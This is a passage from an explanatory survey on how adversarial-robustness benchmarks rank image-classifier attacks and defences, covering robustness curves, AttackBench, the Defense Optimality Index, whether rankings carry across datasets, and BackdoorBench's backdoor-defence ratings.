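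In principle, two curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. In their construction, the images lie along a line, and each classifier's boundary is close to a different class. As the budget grows, attacks start to succeed on a clump of images for one classifier, then for the other, and each clump is large enough to change which classifier is more robust. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are.

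Training for a particular budget is one likely cause of crossings. A method that moves the boundary just beyond the training budget scores well at that budget without making the classifier robust to slightly larger changes, as with G. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found that the curves changed slope at about the training budget, which they regard as a possible sign of this effect. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which compares networks trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, also finds that robustness at one budget does not carry over to others.

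Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for only one perturbation budget, five for a few, and five for a wide range.

### AttackBench

A curve, like a cell, can be too high because the attack was too weak. If the attack misses a smaller change that would have fooled the classifier, the recorded distance is too large. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each attack falls short of the best known result from any attack.

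The benchmark started with nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, including an undefended one for each dataset. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one pass through the network, either forward to compute the scores or backward to compute the gradient. Counting iterations would have been less fair, because some attacks use several passes per iteration and others restart many times. A wrapper around the network counted the passes, stopped the attack at the limit and kept the smallest successful change to the image. Many attack programs return their last attempt instead, which can be worse.

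They then built a frontier for each network by taking, for every image, the smallest change that any attack had found. This is the per-image worst case again, measured as a distance. The frontier's curve is the lowest that the tested attacks can produce together. An attack's score on one network compares its own curve with the frontier:

$$\text{optimality}(a) = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}(a)}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}(\text{frontier})}$$

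Here ρ₀ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and each area is measured under the accuracy curve from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ leaves accuracy at ρ₀, so its area is ρ₀ε₀ and it scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1. For example, if clean accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at 20/255, ρ₀ε₀ is 18 in units of 1/255. If the frontier's area is 6 and the attack's is 7.2, the attack scores (18 − 7.2)/(18 − 6) = 0.9.

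The final score is the average over the networks for that dataset. Averaging reduces the risk of rewarding an attack that suits only one network, but it can hide an attack that works best against one defence. The frontier is only an estimate, since all the attacks could miss the same small change.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original authors. They report 815 experiments, although the numbers they list for the two datasets add up to 650. On CIFAR-10, a version of AutoAttack's PGD that tries several target labels had the best score in ℓ∞, 97.6%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which supports combining attacks.

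Different implementations of the same attack gave very different results. APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ with the original code and 77.5% with the ART library's code. In ℓ1, Cinà and colleagues report a drop from 90.9% to 26%. Part of that gap may come from a difference in the attacks as well as the code, because their results table lists the 90.9% for a variant designed for ℓ1 and the low score for ordinary APGD.

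Cinà and colleagues trace much of the difference between the ART version and the original code to a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points and the original code from one, so the ART version uses up its queries before it can try smaller budgets. With more queries it might do much better. The original code is not always best. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, it scored 39.1%, compared with 97% for the AdvLib library, which used a different loss function by default. They also describe three bugs that make attacks crash.

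Using one library throughout at least gives every defence the same version of each attack, but results collected from several papers may reflect differences between libraries as well as between defences.

### Adversarial Frontiers

AttackBench ranks attacks, but *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses similar frontiers to rank defences. It covers 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, each tested on 1,000 images per norm (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞).

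Running every attack at full length on every new defence would be expensive, so they first chose a set of attacks for each norm. The choice starts with no attacks. At each step, a program considers giving one attack a larger allowance of queries, up to 1,000 for a single run, and calculates how much this would raise the set's average AttackBench score per extra query:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{extra queries}}$$

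The method is greedy, meaning that at each step it makes the change with the largest gain, without planning ahead. It stops when it has spent the total query allowance or no change helps. Scionis and colleagues saved the sets at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. For ℓ∞, the largest set has 7,500 queries for two versions of APGD, adapted to look for the smallest perturbation, and 4,500 for two other attacks.

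The sets were chosen using 17 of the defences and checked on the other 13. Average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the sets do not seem to be overfitted to the first group.

With 12,000 queries, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 held-out defences in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison may be slightly unfair to AutoAttack, which tests one budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which make AutoAttack look weaker wherever the true curve falls below them.

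Their score for defences is the Defense Optimality Index, or DOI. For each image, they take the largest of the distances that the defences in the pool achieved. These distances form a defence frontier, which describes an imaginary classifier that does as well on each image as the best real defence. The index divides the area under a defence's curve by the area under this frontier:

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area}(f)}{\text{area}(\text{defence frontier})} = \frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_{g} d_i(g)}$$

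The maximum runs over all defences g in the pool. The second form follows because the area under a curve is the mean distance. For G and H, the largest distances are 0, 9, 11, 12 and 13, with a mean of 9, so G scores 7.6/9 (84%) and H scores 7.4/9 (82%).

To show why an index was needed, Scionis and colleagues recalculated AutoAttack's ranking at each of the ten budgets. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of this movement probably comes from the smallest and largest budgets. At the smallest, the ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy. At the largest, most defences have near-zero robust accuracy, so tiny gaps decide the order.

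Their published figures also allow a more direct check of how much the index changes. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, it changes very little. Among the defences with any accuracy left at 8/255, none is more than two places away from its position under AutoAttack at that budget. In ℓ2, where the standard budget is 0.5, the differences are much larger:

| Defence | Trained for | Accuracy at 0.5 (%) | Rank at 0.5 | Rank by index |
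|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 71.1 | 4 | 8 |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 70.9 | 5 | 9 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2 | 14 | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9 | 16 | 7 |

C8 rises 11 places, presumably because it loses accuracy slowly as the budget grows beyond 0.5. Scionis and colleagues plot the curves of C9 and C19, which cross each other above that budget.

### Is the index a better ranking?

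Scionis and colleagues list dependence on the pool of defences as a limitation, but the pool affects only the scores, not the order. Every defence's area is divided by the same number, so adding a very strong defence would lower all the other scores by the same factor. The index therefore ranks defences exactly as their mean smallest change does, and the frontier only puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Nash averaging, by contrast, can reorder defences when another is added. Scores from different pools cannot be compared, which is why the team published a fixed reference pool.

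The choice of attacks matters more than the metric or the perturbation budget. All the attacks in the sets rely on gradients, so gradient masking could give a weak defence a high rank. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that need only the network's outputs. AutoAttack already includes one such attack.

The index also has to weight the budgets. The area under the accuracy curve weights every budget equally, up to the largest at which any defence in the pool still classifies an image correctly. A ten-point lead in accuracy between 20/255 and 24/255 therefore counts as much as one between 4/255 and 8/255, even for a user who expects no attack above 8/255. A few very robust images can decide the result. If H's last image needed a change of 23 instead of 13, H's mean would rise from 7.4 to 9.4 and H would overtake G, although its accuracy would be the same at every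 budget below 13/255.

One remedy is to compute the area only up to the largest budget that matters to the user. Up to 8/255, G's area is 6.4 and H's is 5.0, a much clearer lead than over the whole curve. The user must again choose a budget, but the result is less sensitive to the upper limit of a range than to a single budget. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) proposes another score that covers many budgets, based on how confident the classifier is on the worst altered images. That score also requires choosing which budgets to include.

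When one defence's curve lies below another's at every budget, the weights don't affect their ranking. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computing time. More queries can only lower a defence's curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an old one's after 12,000, the tester can reject the new defence without running the other 8,000. In ℓ∞, C9 fell below C6 in this way at every budget.

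### Rankings under different norms

The index removes the need to choose a perturbation budget within a norm, but each norm still has its own ranking. The table gives the ranks of seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences.

| Defence | Trained for | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
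| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C12 | ℓ∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6 ranks first in ℓ∞ and 14th in ℓ1, while C8 ranks first in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ∞. Their accuracies also differ widely. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, C6 has 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and C8 has 35.5%. At an ℓ1 budget of 12, C6 has 9.1% and C8 has 52.0%.

These defences differ in many ways besides the norm used in training, such as network size and amount of training data. C10 and C11 make a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and a training method. C11, trained for ℓ2, ranks well ahead of C10 in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and only three places behind it in ℓ∞.

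Training for several norms did not guarantee a good rank in each. C9 was trained for three norms and still ranks 15th in ℓ∞. C12 was trained only for ℓ∞, yet it never ranks below eighth, the best lowest rank of any defence. Someone who doesn't know which kind of change an attacker will use might prefer C12 to C6, but an ℓ∞ leaderboard would not show C12's ranks in the other norms.

Two classifiers' robustness curves can cross in one norm but not in another. Risse and colleagues give an example with two linear classifiers. One is at least as robust as the other at every ℓ∞ budget, but their ℓ2 curves cross, so their ranking in ℓ2 depends on the budget. Even ℓ∞ curves that cover every budget therefore cannot replace a test in ℓ2.

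### The case for a fixed budget

Designers usually claim that a defence is robust up to a stated budget, and the direct way to check this is to attack at that budget. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues therefore use threat models that match the ones used to train the submitted networks, and they take their budgets from earlier papers.

Attacks can also be stronger when they are run at only one budget. In ℓ∞, the most widely used threat model, the sets chosen by Scionis and colleagues did at least as well as AutoAttack on only five of the 13 held-out defences, even with 12,000 queries. The budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more on average and used fewer queries, between 192 and 6,691 depending on the defence. In ℓ2, however, the new sets were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 defences at the standard budget, and lowered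 accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average.

Very large budgets are a poor basis for a ranking. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between images of different classes in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the closest pair was 0.27 apart in ℓ∞, or about 69/255. They conclude that every classifier must trade accuracy against robustness at budgets from about 0.25 upwards. The conflict actually starts by 0.135, because the picture halfway between those two is within that distance of both, and a classifier can give it only one label. PGD training overtook TRADES at a budget of 0.15, which is already above 0.135.

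The same measurement suggests that the usual budgets could be larger. Half the smallest distance is about 34/255 in ℓ∞, over four times the standard 8/255. In ℓ2 it is about 1.8, compared with the standard 0.5, so C8's slow loss of accuracy above 0.5 may be an advantage. These limits are generous, since a change can make a picture unrecognisable without turning it into another picture in the collection. Risse and colleagues also complain that they found no stated reasons for the usual budgets.

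A benchmark can keep its fixed budget for the main ranking and also publish the smallest change found that makes the classifier mislabel each image, so readers can calculate accuracy at the budget they care about.

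## Do rankings carry over from one dataset to another?

Most of the rankings described so far come from CIFAR-10, whose images are small, so they may not hold for larger photographs. On the available evidence, a defence that leads by a wide margin on one dataset usually leads on another, but a lead of a few points often doesn't carry over.

Rankings on two datasets can disagree for three reasons. A defence may work better on one kind of picture, its developers may have tuned it better for one dataset, or the two rankings may include different defences. Poor tuning or a change in the defences compared can be mistaken for a real difference between datasets.

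### What changes between datasets

| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Longest ℓ2 change within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 0.3 (76.5/255) | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

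The last column is the budget multiplied by the square root of the number of values in each picture. ImageNet's budget is half of CIFAR-10's, but its pictures have 49 times as many values, so an attacker who uses the whole budget makes a change 3.5 times as long. A longer change may help a defence that looks for traces of the attack, and hurt one that has to label the picture correctly despite the attack.

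More classes give an attacker more wrong labels to aim for, and often mean fewer examples of each class. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* notes that CIFAR-100 is sparser and harder than CIFAR-10 because it has the same number of pictures but only 600 per class. A method that needs many examples of each class could drop in the ranking. The number of classes also affects how thorough the test is. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try nine wrong labels, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but a small fraction of the 999 on ImageNet. A defence that is weak only against the other 990 could score too high on ImageNet.

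The smaller perturbation budget used on ImageNet can change the ranking of defences by itself. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tests 55 ImageNet classifiers in a benchmark called ARES-Bench, including two adversarially trained versions of ResNet152. One was trained at 4/255 and the other, which also has a denoising component, at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, the first is more accurate at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget (46.7% to 41.0%), but the second is more accurate at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

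The "same defence" on another dataset is usually a newly trained network. A CIFAR-10 network has ten outputs and cannot label ImageNet pictures, so developers have to train a new one, and they often change the training recipe to save computing time. *Generalist++* (2025), a method meant to reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images caused by adversarial training, uses 3 PGD steps instead of 10 to make the attacked training images for ImageNet. It also reports a different weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and twice as many passes through the data. If such a method ranked lower on ImageNet, the shorter training attack could be the cause.

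Defences that only process the input can sometimes be used on a new dataset without changes. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tests image compression as a defence on Imagenette, which has ten classes, and on 1,000 pictures from the full ImageNet. The general pattern was the same on both, but on ImageNet every defence reduced clean accuracy more, and accuracy fell faster as the attack budget grew.

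A learned purifier, which uses a generative model to redraw each picture before it is classified, depends on its training data. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purifiers trained on CIFAR-10 lose much of their clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, because they push every picture towards one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The paper's own method, which uses no trained generator, ranks higher relative to them on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. This is only weak evidence that learned purifiers are poorly suited to CIFAR-100 itself, since retraining them on it might close the gap.

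### From MNIST to CIFAR-10

The clearest early failures to carry over involved detectors, defences that try to flag altered images instead of labelling them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Two were networks trained on altered images to recognise new ones. On MNIST, they caught 98.5% and 98% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about the detector. On CIFAR-10, for which their designers had made no claims, catching 70% of the altered images meant also flagging 40% of the clean ones.

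Another detector worked on MNIST because of how the dataset's creators had prepared the digits. It used principal component analysis, which describes each picture as a sum of patterns, starting with those along which the pictures in the dataset differ most. Altered digits used the last patterns much more than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference, which had looked like a general property of adversarial examples, to the border of the pictures. Each MNIST digit sits in the middle of its frame, so the pixels at the edge are almost always exactly zero, and the last 74 of the 784 patterns mostly describe those pixels. The attack made them slightly brighter. On CIFAR-10, the difference between clean and altered pictures disappeared.

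Two other detectors swapped ranks between the datasets. Kernel density estimation flags a picture if the network's internal description of it is unlike those of training pictures with the same label. Dropout randomisation runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags a picture if the answers vary. Kernel density did slightly better on MNIST. When the attacker knew about the detector, fooling the network required an average ℓ2 change of 3.81 with kernel density and 3.68 with dropout, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network.

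A harder dataset can make a defence look better or worse. Kernel density was useless on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset than MNIST, where the altered picture looked more typical of its class than the original did in 80% of cases. Dropout forced attackers to make changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them. It also caught 95% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about it, up from 75% on MNIST.

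Carlini and Wagner advised against relying on MNIST alone and thought ImageNet might become necessary as defences improved. MNIST images have a border that CIFAR-10 images lack, and retuning for CIFAR-10 would not have restored it.

### Image size and detectability

Peter Lorenz and three colleagues later raised a similar objection to CIFAR-10 in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, arguing that results on its small images do not generalise to larger ones. They trained undefended networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and 32-, 64- and 128-pixel-square versions of ImageNet and a celebrity-face dataset. They ran AutoAttack and five other attacks on each network, then trained a detector to recognise the altered images.

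The detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into waves of different frequencies, and passes the strength of each wave to an ordinary statistical classifier. One version reads only the picture. The other also reads the network's internal activations. An attack scores a point when it fools the network and escapes the detector:

$$\text{undetected success} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{share of altered images the detector misses}$$

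The success rate and the final score are both shares of all test images. The table gives ImageNet results, in per cent, for the version that reads only the picture, with AutoAttack at 8/255. DeepFool, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

| Attack | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| PGD | 11.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
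| Carlini–Wagner | 48.3 | 46.0 | 41.3 |
| DeepFool | 53.0 | 48.3 | 51.7 |

AutoAttack and PGD became easier to detect as the pictures grew, probably partly because, at a fixed ε, the L2 norm of the change can be four times as large on a 128-pixel picture as on a 32-pixel one. A smaller ε would have been enough to fool the network on the larger pictures. At 1/255, AutoAttack fooled the 128-pixel ImageNet network on every picture, compared with 56.4% for the CIFAR-10 network.

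The trend is less convincing because this detector performs poorly on ImageNet. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, the published scores imply that the detector trained on AutoAttack images also flagged between 33% and 39% of the clean ones. For DeepFool at 32 pixels, the detector flagged 47% of both the altered and the clean pictures, which is no better than guessing. The version that uses the network's activations was much more accurate, missing at most 0.33% of AutoAttack's pictures at every size, too few to show a trend.

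Lorenz and colleagues tested only undefended networks, so their experiment cannot show whether the ranking of defences changes from one dataset to another. They also used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and all ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study failed when attacks were designed to evade them. Lorenz and colleagues' results do support the narrower claim that the same ε is not an equally hard test at every image size.

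Croce and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many properties, gives the criticism as one reason its main robustness score uses FGSM and PGD. The other reason is that AutoAttack pushes nearly every network without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so it barely distinguishes between them. The paper still reports AutoAttack results.

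### The same defences on two RobustBench lists

RobustBench allows a more direct comparison because some developers submitted networks for several datasets. The collection published by Croce and colleagues has 75 defended networks for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 29 for ImageNet in ℓ∞. Matching networks by paper and architecture gives 28 pairs across the two CIFAR lists, excluding one paper whose variants don't correspond.

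Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a defence's two ranks and n the number of defences, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 512.5}{28 \times 783} \approx 0.86$$

The table shows ten of the 28, with robust accuracy in per cent and ranks out of all 28. The numbers after "WideResNet" are the network's depth and width.

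| Defence | Architecture | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-10 rank | CIFAR-100 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on diffusion-model images | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69 | 42.66 | 1 | 1 |
| MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 with WideResNet-70-16 | 69.71 | 41.80 | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive smoothing | ResNet-152 with WideResNet-70-16 | 68.06 | 38.72 | 3 | 5 |
| SCORE | WideResNet-28-10 | 61.04 | 31.08 | 9 | 17 |
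| Training for large budgets | WideResNet-34-10 | 58.04 | 30.35 | 12 | 20 |
| Light recipe for transformers | XCiT-L12 | 57.58 | 35.08 | 14 | 7 |
| Light recipe for transformers | XCiT-M12 | 57.27 | 34.21 | 16 | 9 |
| Light recipe for transformers | XCiT-S12 | 56.14 | 32.19 | 24 | 11 |
| Pre-training | WideResNet-28-10 | 54.92 | 28.42 | 25 | 25 |
| Progressive hardening | WideResNet-34-10 | 50.72 | 24.57 | 28 | 28 |

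The three XCiT networks rise by 7, 7 and 13 places on CIFAR-100. They are the only transformers among the 28 networks, and without them the correlation is 0.94. The list can't show whether the architecture or its training recipe causes the rise.

Much of the 0.86 correlation comes from the large gaps at the top and bottom. Sixteen of the networks scored between 56% and 62% on CIFAR-10, and among those 16 the correlation between the two datasets is only 0.32. The SCORE network ranked first of the 16 on CIFAR-10 but ninth on CIFAR-100.

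Some of the agreement also reflects network size, since larger networks tend to do better on both datasets whatever the training method. Among the ten networks that use WideResNet-34-10, the correlation is 0.70. Even that may be too high, because developers choose which lists to submit to and might not have submitted a method to the CIFAR-100 list if it did badly there.

There is much less data for the comparison with ImageNet. Seven papers have entries for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and taking the best network from each gives a correlation of 0.93. Only two of the seven used the same architecture on both datasets. MeanSparse comes first on both, but on CIFAR-10 it does slightly worse than the network it modifies, so it ranks first mostly because that network was already good.

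Only four papers appear on all three lists. MeanSparse is first and MixedNUTS second each time. The XCiT recipe beats a method based on filtering training data on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and narrowly loses to it on CIFAR-10.

### How much tuning can move a defence

ARES-Bench shows that a defence's accuracy can vary widely on a single dataset depending on the architecture, so a table entry labelled only "adversarial training" is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to several architectures on ImageNet and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy under attack ranged from 34.1% for ResNet50, an older convolutional network, to 62.3% for the largest Swin, a recent transformer. The best convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L, reached 60.1%.

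Scores vary a good deal even among models with the same architecture. Three adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, each from a different team, scored 30.9%, 34.1% and 36.9%.

The team also varied the training of Swin-S, a smaller Swin, one setting at a time. Without the techniques below, it scored 48.7%. Random changes to the training pictures added 1.0 point, and Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, added another 5.2. Softening the labels and averaging the parameters over time brought the score to 55.6%. ConvNeXt-S scored 54.3%, which is 5.6 points above the first version of Swin-S and 1.3 points below the last.

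Settings that work well on one dataset may also work poorly on another. An earlier study found weight decay useful in adversarial training, but most work of that kind used smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that increasing weight decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered Swin-S's accuracy from 55.4% to 53.7%. They suggest that the other additions to training and the newer architecture already prevented overfitting. If so, a team that copied its CIFAR-10 settings to ImageNet would lose almost two points, enough to fall behind a close competitor.

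### Different competitors

Many benchmarks that cover two datasets cannot be used to compare rankings between them. JPEG compression is the only defence that Dong and colleagues test on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues collected 71 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet in their transfer study, so ranking tenth means something different on each dataset.

Papers often compare fewer methods on the second dataset because running them all would take too much time or computation. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025), which builds robustness into a small synthetic training set, compares its method with only three others on Tiny ImageNet because reproducing results there takes longer. A method can rank several places higher in such a table only because methods that would have beaten it were left out.

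Papers that introduce a defence usually test the same competitors on each dataset, but their results provide little evidence about whether the ranking is stable. For example, *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) compares its method with four others on three datasets. The new method comes first under AutoAttack on all three, by 0.40, 1.96 and 2.17 points. Its developers had good reason to tune it carefully on each dataset, and the ARES-Bench results suggest that tuning alone can produce gaps of that size.

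### Identical training on three datasets

The best way to isolate the effect of the dataset is to compare the same models, trained the same way, on every dataset. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for architectures in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*. They built small networks from a repeated block with six connections, each using one of five operations. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which produce 6,466 distinct architectures.

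They trained every network three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, using PGD with 7 steps at 8/255 and the same settings each time. This took about 107,000 GPU-hours. They then ranked the networks on each dataset by average accuracy under several attacks. They report that the three rankings agreed closely, which they show in a plot without giving a correlation coefficient.

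The training and the competing networks were the same for every dataset, so neither could make the rankings disagree, and few other causes remained. However, the reduced ImageNet has 120 classes and images only 16 pixels on a side, so the study provides no evidence about large photographs. The networks also vary widely in quality, partly because one of the five operations cuts the connection, and a network with too many cuts will do badly on any dataset. As with the RobustBench lists, close agreement over the whole range could therefore hide many changes in order among the best networks.

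Changing the training changed the rankings more than changing the dataset did. Wu and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with an earlier benchmark that used the same architectures with ordinary training. The rank correlation for accuracy was 0.93 under FGSM but only 0.38 under PGD at 8/255, a stronger attack. Ordinary training probably leaves most networks with close to zero accuracy under that PGD attack, which makes their order nearly arbitrary.

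No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do the same for defence methods, comparing one set of defences with equally careful tuning on each dataset. Until one does, a developer choosing between two defences a few points apart on CIFAR-10 would do better to train and attack both on images from their own application.

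## How are backdoor attacks and defences compared pair by pair?

The attacks in the earlier matrices alter the images given to a trained classifier, while backdoor attacks tamper with its training. A backdoor matrix still has one row per defence and one column per attack, but testers have to train networks to fill it, and each cell holds two numbers.

### How testers produce a cell

For example, to test a defence against BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, on CIFAR-10, the tester puts a small white square (the trigger) in a corner of 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and changes their labels to "truck". The poisoning ratio, which is the share of training images altered, is 10%. The tester then trains a network, the victim, on all 50,000 images. The victim learns to recognise the ten classes and also to answer "truck" whenever the square is present. Finally, the tester applies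 the defence and measures the network again.

The two numbers in the cell are clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the percentage of all 10,000 unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. Attack success rate is the percentage of the 9,000 non-truck test images that the network labels "truck" after the tester adds the square. Real trucks are excluded because "truck" is the right answer for them.

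Some benchmarks report a third number, the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly, because a defence can lower the attack success rate without restoring correct predictions. For example, a network that used to classify a cat with a white square as a truck may classify it as a dog after the defence.

Other attacks use different triggers, such as a faint second picture mixed into the whole image (Blended) or a slight warping of the image (WaNet). Some defences look for poisoned images before training, some change how the network is trained, and many repair the trained network with a small set of clean images. A defender with the training data has more information than one with only the trained network, so a ranking that mixes the two reflects differences in available information as well as in method.

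*BackdoorBench*, a public platform and leaderboard by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), always runs the attack first, then applies the defence to the poisoned data and victim models that the attack produced. As in the replay matrices described earlier, nobody redesigns the attack to get round a particular defence.

### The defence effectiveness rating

Wu and colleagues merge the two numbers into a defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

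$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ACC}}) + 1}{2}$$

Δ_ASR is the fall in attack success rate and Δ_ACC is the fall in clean accuracy, both written as fractions. The rating runs from 0 to 1. The table shows five invented outcomes for a hypothetical victim with a clean accuracy of 93% and an attack success rate of 98%.

| Outcome | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | DER |
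|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 93 | 98 | 0.50 |
| P | 91 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Q | 83 | 0 | 0.94 |
| R | 95 | 8 | 0.95 |
| S | 10 | 0 | 0.575 |

For P, the attack success rate falls by 0.90 and clean accuracy by 0.02, so DER is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. Q removes the backdoor completely but loses ten points of accuracy, and its DER is also 0.94. The formula weights a point of attack success and a point of accuracy equally, even if the user cares more about one of them.

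S scores higher than using no defence, even though it reduces the network to guessing among ten classes. R raises clean accuracy by two points, but the formula counts any gain in accuracy as zero, so R gets the same 0.95 as a defence that leaves accuracy at 93%. This affects some of BackdoorBench's results, as explained below.

### BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences. They used five poisoning ratios (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) and four networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and a transformer, ViT-B/16). The four datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, with images 64 pixels on a side). The results form 80 matrices, one for each combination of poisoning ratio, network and dataset, and each matrix has up to 192 cells.

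Most defences rate highly against BadNets. Blended is much harder to remove, and ratings against it are low on all four datasets. ANP, which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights, does well on three datasets but much worse on Tiny ImageNet. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which search for poisoned training images, do badly on all four datasets.

Poisoning more of the training data can make a backdoor easier to remove. For defences that fine-tune the victim model (train it a little more on clean images), the attack success rate often rises with the poisoning ratio and then falls. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how well the victim already fits the clean images. In their example, a victim with 5% poison labels 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changes it, while one with 10% poison labels only 92% correctly and changes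 more.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) can go from useless to effective as the poisoning ratio rises. It picks out the training images that the network learns fastest, on the assumption that they are poisoned, and makes the network unlearn them. Of the 500 images ABL picked against the LC attack on CIFAR-10, none were poisoned when the ratio was 5%, and all were when it was 10%. A matrix of results for only one poisoning ratio could therefore be badly misleading about this defence.

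### Missing cells

A full grid would have 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 pairs, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492. They do not list the 3,868 missing pairs, about a quarter of the grid, or explain why they are missing. If the reported total also includes runs with no defence, 4,828 are missing. A July 2024 revision and the August 2025 journal version describe 20 attacks and 32 defences but still give 11,492 pairs, so the total does not seem to cover the added methods.

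ANP, EP and BNP cannot run on every network because they need information from batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN have these layers, but the standard ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 do not. If all three defences were among the 16, excluding them from those two networks would account for 3 × 12 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 1,440 of the missing cells and leave at least 2,428 unexplained.

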